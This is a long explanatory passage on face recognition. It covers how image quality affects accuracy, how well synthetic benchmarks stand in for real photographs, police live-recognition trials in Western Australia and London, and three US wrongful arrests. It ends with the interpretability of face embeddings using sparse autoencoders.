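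1. **Very low resolution.** It was among the two most harmful factors in the synthetic-face experiment, and in Bhatta's tests its worst setting caused more errors than the strongest blur. At 14 pixels, the networks that Luevano and colleagues tested rejected more than 90% of same-person pairs. Kang's pixelation did little harm, probably because it was much milder.
2. **Blur and noise.** Both cost AdaFace about 12 points in Kang's tests. Cuellar and colleagues did not test noise, so their results can't show whether it is worse than blur.
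3. **Head angle.** The studies disagree most about this factor. Cuellar found large increases in misses, but ArcFace lost only 1.8 points in the line-up test, and some commercial algorithms now match full profiles.
4. **Brightness and contrast.** Changes in brightness did little harm on average, although extreme exposure can erase detail. Contrast cost ArcFace 6.6 points but AdaFace only 0.7.

Lighting may still matter even though brightness ranks low, because adding a constant to every pixel does not reproduce shadows across the nose or cheek, or the noise and motion blur common in photos taken in the dark. Poor lighting can therefore cause much of its harm through the second item on the list.

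### How good are the stand-ins?

The police-image experiment used only one generated picture of each person, so the probe was a damaged copy of the picture in the gallery. A real suspect's picture would also differ from the police portrait in age, expression and camera, so the experiment probably produced too few misses. But the software had to process pictures even when it couldn't find a face in them, which probably added misses. Cuellar and colleagues argue that real systems should do at least as well, but they cite only the second effect. Because the first effect could make real systems do worse, the results don't establish a minimum accuracy for them.

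The generator may also have produced too many look-alikes, because the researchers used a setting that pulls faces towards the average. They acknowledge that synthetic faces may represent too narrow a range of people. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) used 24 networks to compare 12 other synthetic collections with seven real ones. On the two best synthetic collections, the networks ranked in much the same order as on real photographs, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation for another collection was 0.03.

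Even the best two sets of synthetic faces were less reliable for predicting error rates. Overall accuracy on them differed from accuracy on real photographs by about 3 percentage points on average, but the miss rates differed by 24 points when the threshold allowed no false matches. Good synthetic faces can therefore help decide which network is better, but they don't reliably predict how often it will fail at a strict threshold.

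Using software to change the pose of a face can alter other features too. Kang and colleagues used editing software to age faces, open or close the mouth and eyes, and turn the head. AdaFace scored between 96.5% and 96.8% after each of the eight edits. Such similar losses suggest that the editing itself caused much of the loss. Cuellar and colleagues also found that their pose editor changed the error rate even when it did not turn the head, and they shifted their pose curve to compensate.

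Luevano and colleagues trained a small network on faces shrunk in various ways. The version trained at 28 pixels did best on artificially shrunk test pictures, with 80.74% of pairs correct compared with 78.85% for ordinary training. But it had the lowest score on TinyFace, whose faces were already small when the camera recorded them. It scored 49.31 for ranking the right pictures near the top, compared with 52.55 for ordinary training and 54.68 for training at 56 pixels. They attribute this mainly to the difference between simple shrinking and the blur, noise and compression of real cameras.

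Norman and colleagues adjusted the strength of the damage until synthetic and real faces gave similar accuracy. But they had also damaged the real photographs artificially, so this adjustment can't show whether the damage resembles what a real surveillance camera does to an image.

For the open-source networks, Kang and colleagues located and aligned the faces before damaging the pictures. Three commercial services, from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent, had to find the faces in the damaged pictures themselves. With random noise, Tencent's service rejected 48.9% of the samples because it found no face, but it judged 95.9% of the rest correctly. Aliyun's rejected 90.0% and judged 99.2% of the rest correctly. An open-source network tested on the same damage would return a score for every pair, so it could produce wrong matches where a commercial service would return no result. Its accuracy also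 would not show how many pictures the commercial service would reject.

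## Do test results predict accuracy in the street?

Test results predict fairly well how accurate face recognition is on cooperative people and, as far as the few available figures show, how often live scanning gives false alerts. They are a poor guide to the accuracy of police searches with surveillance pictures. Almost no studies have measured how often these searches, including the officers' decisions, lead to the wrong person.

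### How police use differs from the tests

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* that near-perfect benchmark scores do not reflect real use. They point out that NIST mostly tests clear, still pictures, whereas street cameras must cope with crowds, bad weather, blur and sunglasses. The only exception they mention is webcam pictures, but NIST also tests profile, border-lane and kiosk pictures, with poor results for kiosks. However, none of these pictures is a still from a surveillance video.

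Investigators often have only poor images to search with. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a briefing for US legislators, reports that police have used grainy stills and even artists' sketches. It also notes that in NIST's tests the best algorithm made seven times as many errors with webcam-quality pictures as with good ones.

Canmetin and colleagues also consider NIST's gallery of 12 million people too small, because some systems search hundreds of millions of faces. That objection is fair for searches of pictures collected from the web. But a police watchlist for live recognition may hold only a few thousand people, which makes false matches much rarer than in NIST's gallery.

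Police also use settings and pictures that a laboratory would not. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019 at a match threshold of 0.55. The National Physical Laboratory later found that differences between demographic groups were statistically insignificant only at 0.6 or above. Canmetin and colleagues cite an independent review of the London trials that could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, though the others were not necessarily wrong.

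The worst published result comes from the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate at 2017 Champions League* reports that South Wales Police recorded 173 correct alerts and 2,297 false ones. The force blamed poor watchlist pictures from UEFA, Interpol and other agencies, an old NEC algorithm and its own inexperience. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* gives slightly different figures for the match, 2,554 false alerts out of 2,632, and reports that false alerts had fallen to zero by 2022. We can't credit the algorithm alone for the improvement, because the watchlist had also changed.

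### Where the tests hold up

Many uses of face recognition resemble the tests, which is the best reply to the critics. When people unlock a phone or present a passport, they face the camera in reasonable light. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts the error rate in such controlled settings at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions. The leading algorithms have also become much better at side views and other difficult pictures, so failures from 2017 are weak evidence about software installed today.

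Essex Police use Corsight's software, which the National Physical Laboratory has also tested, allowing a rare comparison between a test and results from the street. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory measured a false positive rate of 0.17% with 180,000 people on the watchlist. The Essex watchlists held 1,322 people in total. If the false positive rate shrinks in proportion to the watchlist, the test result implies about five false alerts in the force's 383,356 scans. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports one false alert in those scans.

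This is only a rough check. Essex used different watchlists on different days, so the prediction should be somewhat lower than five, and the force may have used a different threshold or software version from the test. But false alerts in Essex were no more common than the test suggested. The force's figures can't be used to check the hit rate, because they don't include wanted people whom the cameras missed.

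### The Western Australian trial

Western Australia's police scanned faces from marked vans between 22 June and 31 October 2026, using NEC's NeoFace M40 algorithm. The table's figures for the whole trial come from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports the police's September figures, and Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reports those for the first week.

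| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts as a share of faces | Wrong alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | More than 130,000 | 33 | 2 | About 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| Until September | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The September figures of 0.0009% and 3.8% describe the same eight mistakes. The lower figure is the share of scans that wrongly picked someone out, about one in 113,000, which is the risk that matters to a passer-by. An officer who has just received an alert needs the higher figure, because about one alert in 26 pointed to the wrong person. An officer who heard only the lower figure might assume that an alert was almost certainly correct.

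Nine mistakes are too few to estimate either rate precisely. Nine wrong alerts out of 292 are consistent with a true share of wrong alerts anywhere from about 1.4% to 6%.

Neither percentage treats it as an error when a wanted person walks past without setting off an alert. Each person missed this way still adds one to the number of faces scanned, which makes the lower percentage look slightly better. A broken system that never produced an alert would have an error rate of 0% by that measure.

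Deleting unmatched faces immediately protects the privacy of passers-by, but it means the police can't tell from their records how many suspects the system missed. The police describe their threshold as conservative, which usually means more misses. In the National Physical Laboratory's Corsight test, with the threshold that produced no false alerts, the software missed 17% of the volunteers' walks past the cameras. The Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that the system may miss children and people whose reference pictures are several years old.

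The conditions were also better than in many police searches. The assessment calls for the newest and best available pictures on the watchlist, and for checks on camera height, angle, lighting and glare before each deployment. An investigator with an old security video can't make any of these choices, so the trial is not evidence of how accurate such a search would be.

Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls the final 0.00065% a false match rate, but that term normally refers to a single comparison between two faces. The system compared each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist. Biometric Update's report on the first week put the list at about 4,000 people, while AAP's *AI assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* gives 8,000. If the list had 4,000 people, nine mistakes is about one in 600 million comparisons. The same software with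 the same threshold would produce many more false alerts if the watchlist had millions of people.

In Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argues that the error rate won't be known until the courts have dealt with the 122 people arrested. If half of them were not convicted, he says, the rate would be 50%. But a court decides whether someone committed an offence, so it may acquit someone the camera identified correctly. Police commissioner Col Blanch said officers spoke to all nine wrongly identified people and arrested none of them.

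### One alert in half a million faces

British Transport Police used the same NEC algorithm at London railway stations from February to July 2026. They scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called this a "100 per cent fail rate" in Professional Security's *Facial Recognition on London Underground*.

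That percentage is as misleading as 0.00065%. One more alert, if correct, would have halved it. London had less than a third as many false alerts per face scanned as Western Australia, but one false alert is too few for a reliable comparison.

Western Australia and London differed mainly in correct alerts. Western Australia had 283, about one for every 4,900 faces, and London had none. Sampson, formerly Britain's biometrics commissioner, argues in *Can police facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?* that the number of alerts depends more on who is on the watchlist than on the technology. The British force told reporters that it had begun with a limited watchlist, according to CNews' *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (2026).

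Officers in the trial also found, without help from the software, people wanted by the courts and other police forces. The system missed any of them who were on the watchlist and had walked past the cameras, but it could not have found the others. The published figures do not separate the two groups.

### Three wrongful arrests

Live systems scan for people police have already named, but investigators also use face recognition to identify strangers. Three recent American cases show how such a search can lead to the arrest of someone hundreds of miles from the crime.

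Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had security footage of a bank fraud in which a woman used a forged military identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars. A face recognition search returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old in Tennessee. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the officer in charge appears to have compared the result only with her social media accounts and driving-licence photograph. Her bank records later showed that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. According to the Federation of American Scientists, she had spent nearly six months in jail.

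In 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran stills from grainy surveillance footage through face recognition software, which returned Robert Dillon as a "93% match". He told police that he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that the match was the key evidence police used against his alibi. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and in June 2026 Dillon sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union.

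In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car in a supermarket car park from a stranger who gave him a fake Georgia ID. He later learned that the car was stolen. Action News Jax's *JSO* reports that an investigator searched for matches to the car-park video and the ID, and the face recognition system returned Jalil Richardson as an "85% match". The buyer and his brother, who had spent about half an hour with the seller, then picked Richardson from photo line-ups. Two judges found probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail before his lawyer produced timesheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away.

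### What can "85% match" mean?

Richardson's 85% is a similarity score. Such scores are not probabilities, and their meaning depends on the developer's scale. If a developer converts the cosine c to a percentage with the formula 50 × (1 + c), a cosine of 0.7 becomes 85%, but a cosine of 0, which is typical of two unrelated faces, becomes 50%.

The sheriff's office in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* describes the score as "a probability rating" of how similar the patterns in two photographs are, which confuses similarity with probability. The office correctly adds that image quality and the angle of the face can change the score.

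An 85% match is stronger evidence when pictures of different people rarely score that high and when the gallery is small. If one pair of strangers in a million reaches 85%, a search of a gallery of 10 million people will match about ten innocent people at that level. If one pair in a billion does, about one search in 100 will match an innocent person. A higher score can still be a false match, as Dillon's 93% was.

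Even a correct match can lead police to an innocent person. Suppose a thief sells a stolen car and gives the buyer a fake licence with a stranger's photograph on it. A search with that photograph could correctly identify the stranger. Better software would make this mistake more likely because it would find him more reliably. To prevent it, police must check whether the person in the photograph is the one who sold the car.

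### Was it the software or the police?

The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition decided Richardson's arrest, because two witnesses also identified him. But the witnesses saw his photograph only because the software had selected it. They may have picked a look-alike because of the same resemblance that put him at the top of the search results, as in Argueta and colleagues' line-up experiment.

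According to Dillon's lawsuit, quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, police choose the other faces in a line-up for their similarity to the suspect, not to the offender. The suspect the software selected may therefore be the only person in the line-up who closely resembles the offender.

Detroit has changed its rules to address this. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in 2020, a 2024 court settlement barred detectives from basing a line-up only on a face recognition lead. They also can't seek an arrest warrant based only on that lead and a line-up identification. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes removing the software's suggestion from the file and checking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. In Richardson's case, Reason found no investigative step other than the line-ups, though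 a call to his employer could have exposed the mistake.

These cases support the argument that many failures come from police procedure. Jacksonville's sheriff said he would reject a face recognition hit offered as probable cause. But each investigation started with a false match, so the software contributed too. The pictures were also often poor. The Federation of American Scientists describes how Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search with a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. Better software might have produced fewer false leads, and a quality check might have stopped the search, but checking the suspect's whereabouts would have helped regardless of which algorithm the police used.

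### Why the number of known cases is not an error rate

By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people whom US police had arrested since 2019 because of false face recognition matches, according to Reason. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine in March. In April, the ACLU described Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth publicly known case, although police had arrested her in 2021. The total can therefore rise when an old case becomes public, even if mistakes have not recently increased.

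Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches or arrests in which police used face recognition, and no national total is available. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests using face recognition in their first five years with it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Dividing the 15 cases by that figure would not give an error rate, because the cases come from the whole country and a different period.

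The 15 cases are a minimum, because a defendant may never learn that police used face recognition, or may plead guilty without an investigation that would expose the mistake. The ACLU's count also leaves out false matches that officers rejected and offenders whom the software missed. It shows that wrongful arrests happen, but not whether they follow one search in 1,000 or one in a million.

### What would a realistic test record?

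The Policing Project distinguishes between three kinds of test. A technology test, such as NIST's, measures the algorithm alone. A scenario test sends volunteers through an imitation of the real setting. An operational test measures the system that an agency actually uses, with its own pictures, gallery, settings and staff. For a police search, an operational test would need at least the following records:

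| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The original image, including its source and any editing | Separate error rates for poor light, steep angles and small faces |
| The size of the gallery, the age of its pictures and whether it contains the person sought | Distinguishing a missed person from one whom the software could not have found |
| The software version, threshold and number of candidates returned | Repeating the test and comparing settings |
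| All results, including searches that produced no lead | Calculating rates from every search, not only successful ones |
| The reviewer's decision and the evidence gathered afterwards | Separating software errors from mistakes by officers |
| The person's true identity, established without using the match | Deciding which results were right |

The true identity of the person in each picture is the hardest information to obtain. Police could use solved cases in which fingerprints or DNA established who was in the picture, but these pictures may be easier to match than those from unsolved cases. Testers could also film volunteers with ordinary surveillance cameras and mix their pictures into routine searches without telling the reviewers. If only half the volunteers had portraits in the gallery, the test could measure both missed matches and false leads.

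Tests of live systems also need volunteers, because testers can count a miss only if they know that someone on the watchlist walked past. To measure a hit rate of about 90% to within three percentage points, they would need nearly 400 volunteers. Having fewer people walk past repeatedly would provide less information, because someone the system misses once is more likely to be missed again. If the police intend to use the system on children, or in rain and darkness, the tests would have to cover those cases too.

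Testing for false alerts requires many more faces. In a British immigration trial at the port of Holyhead, the system scanned about 7,500 faces without a false alert, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition for immigration*. This is good evidence that the false alert rate was below the trial's target of 0.1%, but the true rate could still have been one in 2,500, about 60 times the rate in Western Australia.

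The Western Australia Police Force plans to review detection accuracy and false positives, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), but it can't calculate a hit rate from alerts alone. Live trials across Britain and Europe have had similar weaknesses. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West' with inadequate safeguards* describes a study that found the trials had failed to show clear benefits. The Policing Project says there is no agreed protocol for operational tests of investigative searches, and suggests that the US Congress direct an agency such as NIST to write one.

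## Why can the network not say why two faces match?

A face recognition network outputs only an embedding, so it leaves no record of reasons. An investigator who wants to know why two pictures scored 85% faces three obstacles. The company that sold the software usually keeps it secret. Nobody has a correct explanation to compare a proposed one with. And the numbers in an embedding have no labels, so even someone with full access to the network can't interpret them.

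Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove. Groß, Heindorf and Terhörst (2025) note in *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems* that methods which trace a score back through the network need access to its inner workings. Outsiders can only change the picture and watch how the score changes, which is how some heat maps work. A company could publish its network, but researchers have had open networks such as ArcFace for years and still can't read the reasons for a match from them.

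Researchers can check a network's decisions against the names of the people in the pictures, but they have no comparable list of correct explanations for why two pictures match, and this is harder to fix. A forensic examiner might point to the shape of an ear, but the network may have reached the same result from the eyebrows. An explanation can therefore convince people without describing the network's calculation. A complete and exact description can also be useless, because a person can't learn why two faces match from a list of the 512 products that add up to the score.

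### Why no single number has a fixed meaning

We can't explain a match from those products, because the way the system calculates scores gives the individual numbers no fixed meaning. Even if the 40th product is the largest, we can't conclude that some particular feature measured by the 40th number mattered most.

The earlier three-number example shows why. The first two photographs had the embeddings (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). If an engineer rotates every embedding in the system by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two numbers, these two become (0.99, 0.14, 0) and (0.99, −0.14, 0).

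| | First product | Second product | Third product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.96 |
| After rotation | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.96 |

Before the rotation, the first two numbers contribute equally to the match score. Afterwards, the first contributes more than the total score, and the second slightly lowers it. The third photograph still scores 0.48 against the first, so every decision stays the same and an operator would notice no change.

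The same is true of any rotation in 512 dimensions. If a and b are two embeddings and R is the table of numbers that describes the rotation, then

$$(Ra)\cdot(Rb) = a^{\top}R^{\top}R\,b = a\cdot b$$

because R^⊤ reverses the rotation that R performs. Training does not settle the matter either. The ArcFace loss depends only on the angles between embeddings and centres, so rotating them all together leaves the loss unchanged. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, write that computationally "any orthogonal basis is as good as any other", meaning any set of axes at right angles. They consider it extremely unlikely that training would happen to produce axes that people can interpret.

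The score and the loss don't depend on the choice of axes, but other parts of a network may. For example, many layers replace negative numbers with zero. If the network did this to the rotated embeddings, the second would become (0.99, 0, 0), and after rescaling to length 1 its score against the first would rise from 0.96 to 0.99. If a network ends with such a step, some rotations would change its scores, so its axes may acquire some meaning.

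*Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) reports that neurons in the higher layers of DeepID2+, an early face network, responded very selectively to particular people and to identity-related attributes. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) also found a subset of units selective for identity, which could also tell unfamiliar faces apart.

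Rotation also preserves any meaningful directions relative to the embeddings. If the embeddings of bearded men are all shifted in one direction from everyone else's, rotating all the embeddings rotates that direction with them, and the shift remains. An embedding can therefore contain information about beards even if none of its 512 numbers represents beards on its own.

### What researchers can read from an embedding

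Parde and colleagues measured how much each of the 512 numbers contributes by deleting the others. They used a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 people, and tested it on about 22,000 pictures of 3,531 people. They kept random selections of the numbers and measured how often two pictures of the same person scored higher than two pictures of different people, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

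| Numbers kept | Same-person pair scores higher |
|---|---|
| 512 | Almost 100% |
| 16 | 95% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 72% |

The result hardly depended on which numbers were kept. A result of 95% would be far too low for a police search, but it shows that information about identity is spread across the whole embedding. The numbers are also not copies of one another, since 95% of the correlations between them were below 0.17, so a match can't be traced to any small group of them.

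On average, differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in each number the network uses to describe a face, compared with 0.45% for gender and 0.2% for viewpoint. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because with only about six pictures per person, chance alone would attribute roughly 16% of the variation to identity, and because differences between people include gender. Still, gender and viewpoint have very little effect on any single number.

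Simple statistical models given all 512 numbers in an embedding predicted gender correctly for 91.1% of pictures and estimated yaw, the left-right angle of the face, to within about 7 degrees. Given only 32 numbers, they estimated yaw no better than guessing.

Parde and colleagues then rotated the axes using principal component analysis, which places the first axis along the direction in which the embeddings vary most, the second along the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. Most information about identity lay on roughly the first 150 new axes, gender on the next 50, and viewpoint on those after 200. The rotation therefore largely separated three kinds of information that were mixed in each of the original 512 numbers.

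Groß and colleagues report that an attacker can also infer age, ethnicity and even health status from embeddings. They describe a way to infer gender without understanding what the numbers mean. The attacker compares an unknown embedding with those of known women and known men, and picks the gender with the higher average score. If the averages are 0.06 for women and 0.02 for men, the attacker guesses that the person is a woman. Such attacks still work against techniques meant to hide this information.

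### Why training for identity keeps other information

Some of this information helps the network tell people apart. A person's apparent gender rarely changes between photographs, so a direction that separates men from women rules out about half of the wrong people. A beard or a pair of glasses can help in the same way if it appears in most of an actor's training pictures.

Camera angle doesn't help identify anyone, but the training loss doesn't force the network to remove it. Deng and colleagues measured an average angle of 38 degrees between a training picture's embedding and the centre of its person's cluster. At that angle, 38% of the embedding's squared length is perpendicular to the direction of the centre. This part can vary with camera angle or lighting, and training does little to reduce it once the embedding is clearly closest to the right person's centre. In 512 dimensions, an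 embedding can move in many directions without approaching another person's centre. Parde and colleagues conclude that networks recognise people by managing information about the image, not by filtering it out.

To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Reading a feature from an embedding does not show that it affected a match, because a statistical model can pick up a very small trace of yaw that hardly changes any score. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) make this point about image networks in general in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*.

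### Splitting an embedding into features

The methods so far require someone to decide in advance what to look for, such as gender or yaw. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for meaningful directions without such instructions. The idea is that the 512 numbers may encode thousands of features, such as beards, hats and face shapes, most of which are absent from any one picture. If so, a few active features from a large dictionary could describe each embedding.

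In the version that Stevens and colleagues use, an embedding x passes through two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step turns x into f, a list of thousands of feature strengths. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which switches those features off. The second step rebuilds the embedding as x̂. It multiplies each feature's direction, stored as a column of W_dec, by the feature's strength, then adds up the results and a fixed offset, b_dec. If one feature has a strength of 0.5, another has 0.3 and the rest are off, x̂ is 0.5 times the first feature's direction plus 0.3 times the second's, plus b_dec.

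Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to reduce

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises differences between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. The second penalises feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Because the second penalty also makes the remaining features weaker than they should be, a version called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

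Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem of arbitrary axes. If an engineer rotates every embedding, the dictionary directions can rotate with them, and the feature strengths stay the same. But training rewards only reconstructing each embedding accurately and using few features to do it, so a feature may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

A person or another program has to name the features afterwards, and a plausible name can be wrong. In DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, Stevens and colleagues found a feature that was active on pictures of Brazil, but the pictures that activated it most strongly showed lamps.

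### Naming features by hand

*FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, 2025) applied four kinds of sparse autoencoder to two face networks, a convolutional network trained with AdaFace and a transformer called SwinFace. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 65,536 features and learned from the embeddings of Glint360K, a very large public collection of face photographs.

The researchers sampled 200 features from each autoencoder, each active in one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 pictures. They rejected features that responded to only one person. Two examiners independently looked at up to 256 of the pictures that activated each feature most strongly, and the feature received a name only if they agreed. The 16 published examples include infants, baseball caps, eyeglasses, older men with beards, and the bindi, a mark worn on the forehead.

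Rot and colleagues acknowledge that relatively few features had an obvious meaning. Very rare features were active in too few pictures to judge, and most of the very common ones they inspected showed no recognisable pattern.

The researchers also asked 89 people, recruited from their research groups and social circles, to describe in their own words what the pictures for each of 11 named features had in common. At least 95% gave answers similar to the examiners' for infants, caricatures, older men with beards, bald white men, young Asian men and obstructed mouths. Only 25% did so for squinting, 19% for red cheeks and 17% for large foreheads. The survey tests whether people see the same pattern in a set of pictures, but not whether the network uses it.

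The researchers tested the names more directly by editing photographs to remove or reverse the named feature. They used 62 pairs of original and edited photographs for the bindi and 16 pairs for each of the other features.

| Name of the feature | Edit | Strength before | Strength after | Similarity score, original against edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men, beards | Beard removed | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
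| Bald white men | Hair added | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Baseball caps | Cap removed | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Eyeglasses | Glasses removed | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Bindi | Bindi removed | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

All five features became much weaker, which is good evidence that they respond to what the edits removed. The average similarity scores stayed well above the match thresholds of 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace.

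Rot and colleagues also conclude that the edits usually switched off only the named feature, because the number of active features barely changed. For the beard edits, it fell from 942 to 940. But the count would also stay about the same if some features switched off while others switched on, or if many changed in strength. A similarity score of 0.73 means removing the beard turned the embedding by 43 degrees. The beard feature was slightly weaker than the average active feature in that autoencoder, so losing it alone is unlikely to have caused such a large turn. Other features probably changed too, either because the beard affected them or because the editing software altered more than the beard.

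Some features may partly represent particular people. The 256 pictures that most strongly activated the "older men, beards" feature showed only 65 people, and 77 of the pictures were of the same person. For the bindi feature, the top 256 pictures showed 41 people, and 92 were of the same person. The pictures that activated a feature least showed 196 different people on average.

### Naming features with words

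In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) automated the naming and edited embeddings directly. They studied four networks: two trained with AdaFace, one with ArcFace and one with CosFace.

A user starts with phrases that describe a concept. For baldness, these were "bald person", "hairless head" and "visible scalp", with opposites such as "thick hair". CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, scores how well each face picture fits the phrases. The software takes the 1,024 best and 1,024 worst matches and looks for features that are active much more often in the best matches. A feature active in 60% of the bald faces and 2% of the others would score 0.58. A feature keeps its name only if CLIP finds the concept in at least 80% of the 10,000 pictures, each of a different person, that activate the feature most strongly.

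This search finds features for concepts somebody thinks to look for. It doesn't show how many of the other features have a meaning people could recognise.

SCOUT also uses much shorter lists of features than FaceMINT. The table compares it with FaceMINT's TopK autoencoders, using figures from Todorov and colleagues.

| | FaceMINT, TopK | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 65,536 | 8,192 |
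| Active features per embedding | 200 or 400 | 32 on average |
| Cosine between original and rebuilt embedding | About 1.00 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

Neither option gives a description that is both short and complete. A cosine of 0.77 to 0.83 leaves 31% to 41% of the embedding's squared length unexplained. FaceMINT's autoencoders capture almost all of the embedding, but a list of 400 features is hardly simpler than the 512 numbers it describes, and the autoencoder that found the beard feature needed more than 900 features.

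To test a name, Todorov and colleagues add some of the feature's direction to an embedding and rescale the result to length 1:

$$x' = \frac{x + \alpha d}{\lVert x + \alpha d \rVert}$$

Here d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the step. A decoder, which is a network that turns embeddings back into pictures, produces a picture from the changed embedding. CLIP then scores the picture against phrases that were not used to choose the feature. With α at 0.4, the baldness score rose by between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the network. For four other concepts, two separately trained decoders showed changes in the same direction but of different sizes, which makes it less likely that the effect was an artifact of one decoder.

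The researchers also compared SCOUT with StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, which edit a picture and then compute a new embedding from the edited version. The first number in each cell is the largest average rise in the attribute score that the method reached in enough of the tests. The second is the cosine between the original and changed embeddings.

| Attribute | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
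| Bald | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.49 | 0.88 / 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.71 | 0.96 / 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.46 |

SCOUT changed the embeddings much less for similar gains, except for "East Asian", where its gain was smaller. But its high cosines are partly due to the size of the step. If d is at right angles to x, a step of 0.4 leaves a cosine of 0.93 regardless of what d represents. The comparison also doesn't include real photographs of the same people with and without hair, which would show whether the edited embeddings resemble real ones.

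Another test measured how often editing an embedding caused a missed match. The researchers edited one embedding in each pair from Labeled Faces in the Wild, with α at 1, along each direction in the dictionary in turn. The threshold accepted 1% of different-person pairs. Without editing, the four networks missed between 0.20% and 0.33% of same-person pairs. Editing along the most harmful direction raised this to between 0.63% and 0.73%.

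Todorov and colleagues call the miss rate essentially unchanged because it rose by at most half a percentage point, but edits in the worst direction doubled or tripled the misses. At the much stricter thresholds that large searches need, the same edits could cause many more misses.

### Why a feature called "beard" does not explain a match

Suppose a system with a threshold of 0.5 wrongly matches two bearded men with a score of 0.55. In a sparse autoencoder, a feature named "beard" has a strength of 0.3 for both embeddings. If its direction has length 1, the feature contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the score. Ignoring rescaling, the score without it would be about 0.46 and the system would reject the pair, so the beards seem to have caused the false match.

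The name may be misleading, however. FaceMINT's feature responded most strongly to older men with beards, and the pictures that activated it least included older men without beards and bearded men who weren't old. Removing the beard switched the feature off, but Rot and colleagues did not test whether making the face look younger would do the same.

The feature is also only a small part of the calculation. Leaving out the fixed offset, the score of two rebuilt embeddings is

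$$\hat{a}\cdot\hat{b} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(a)\, f_j(b)\, (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

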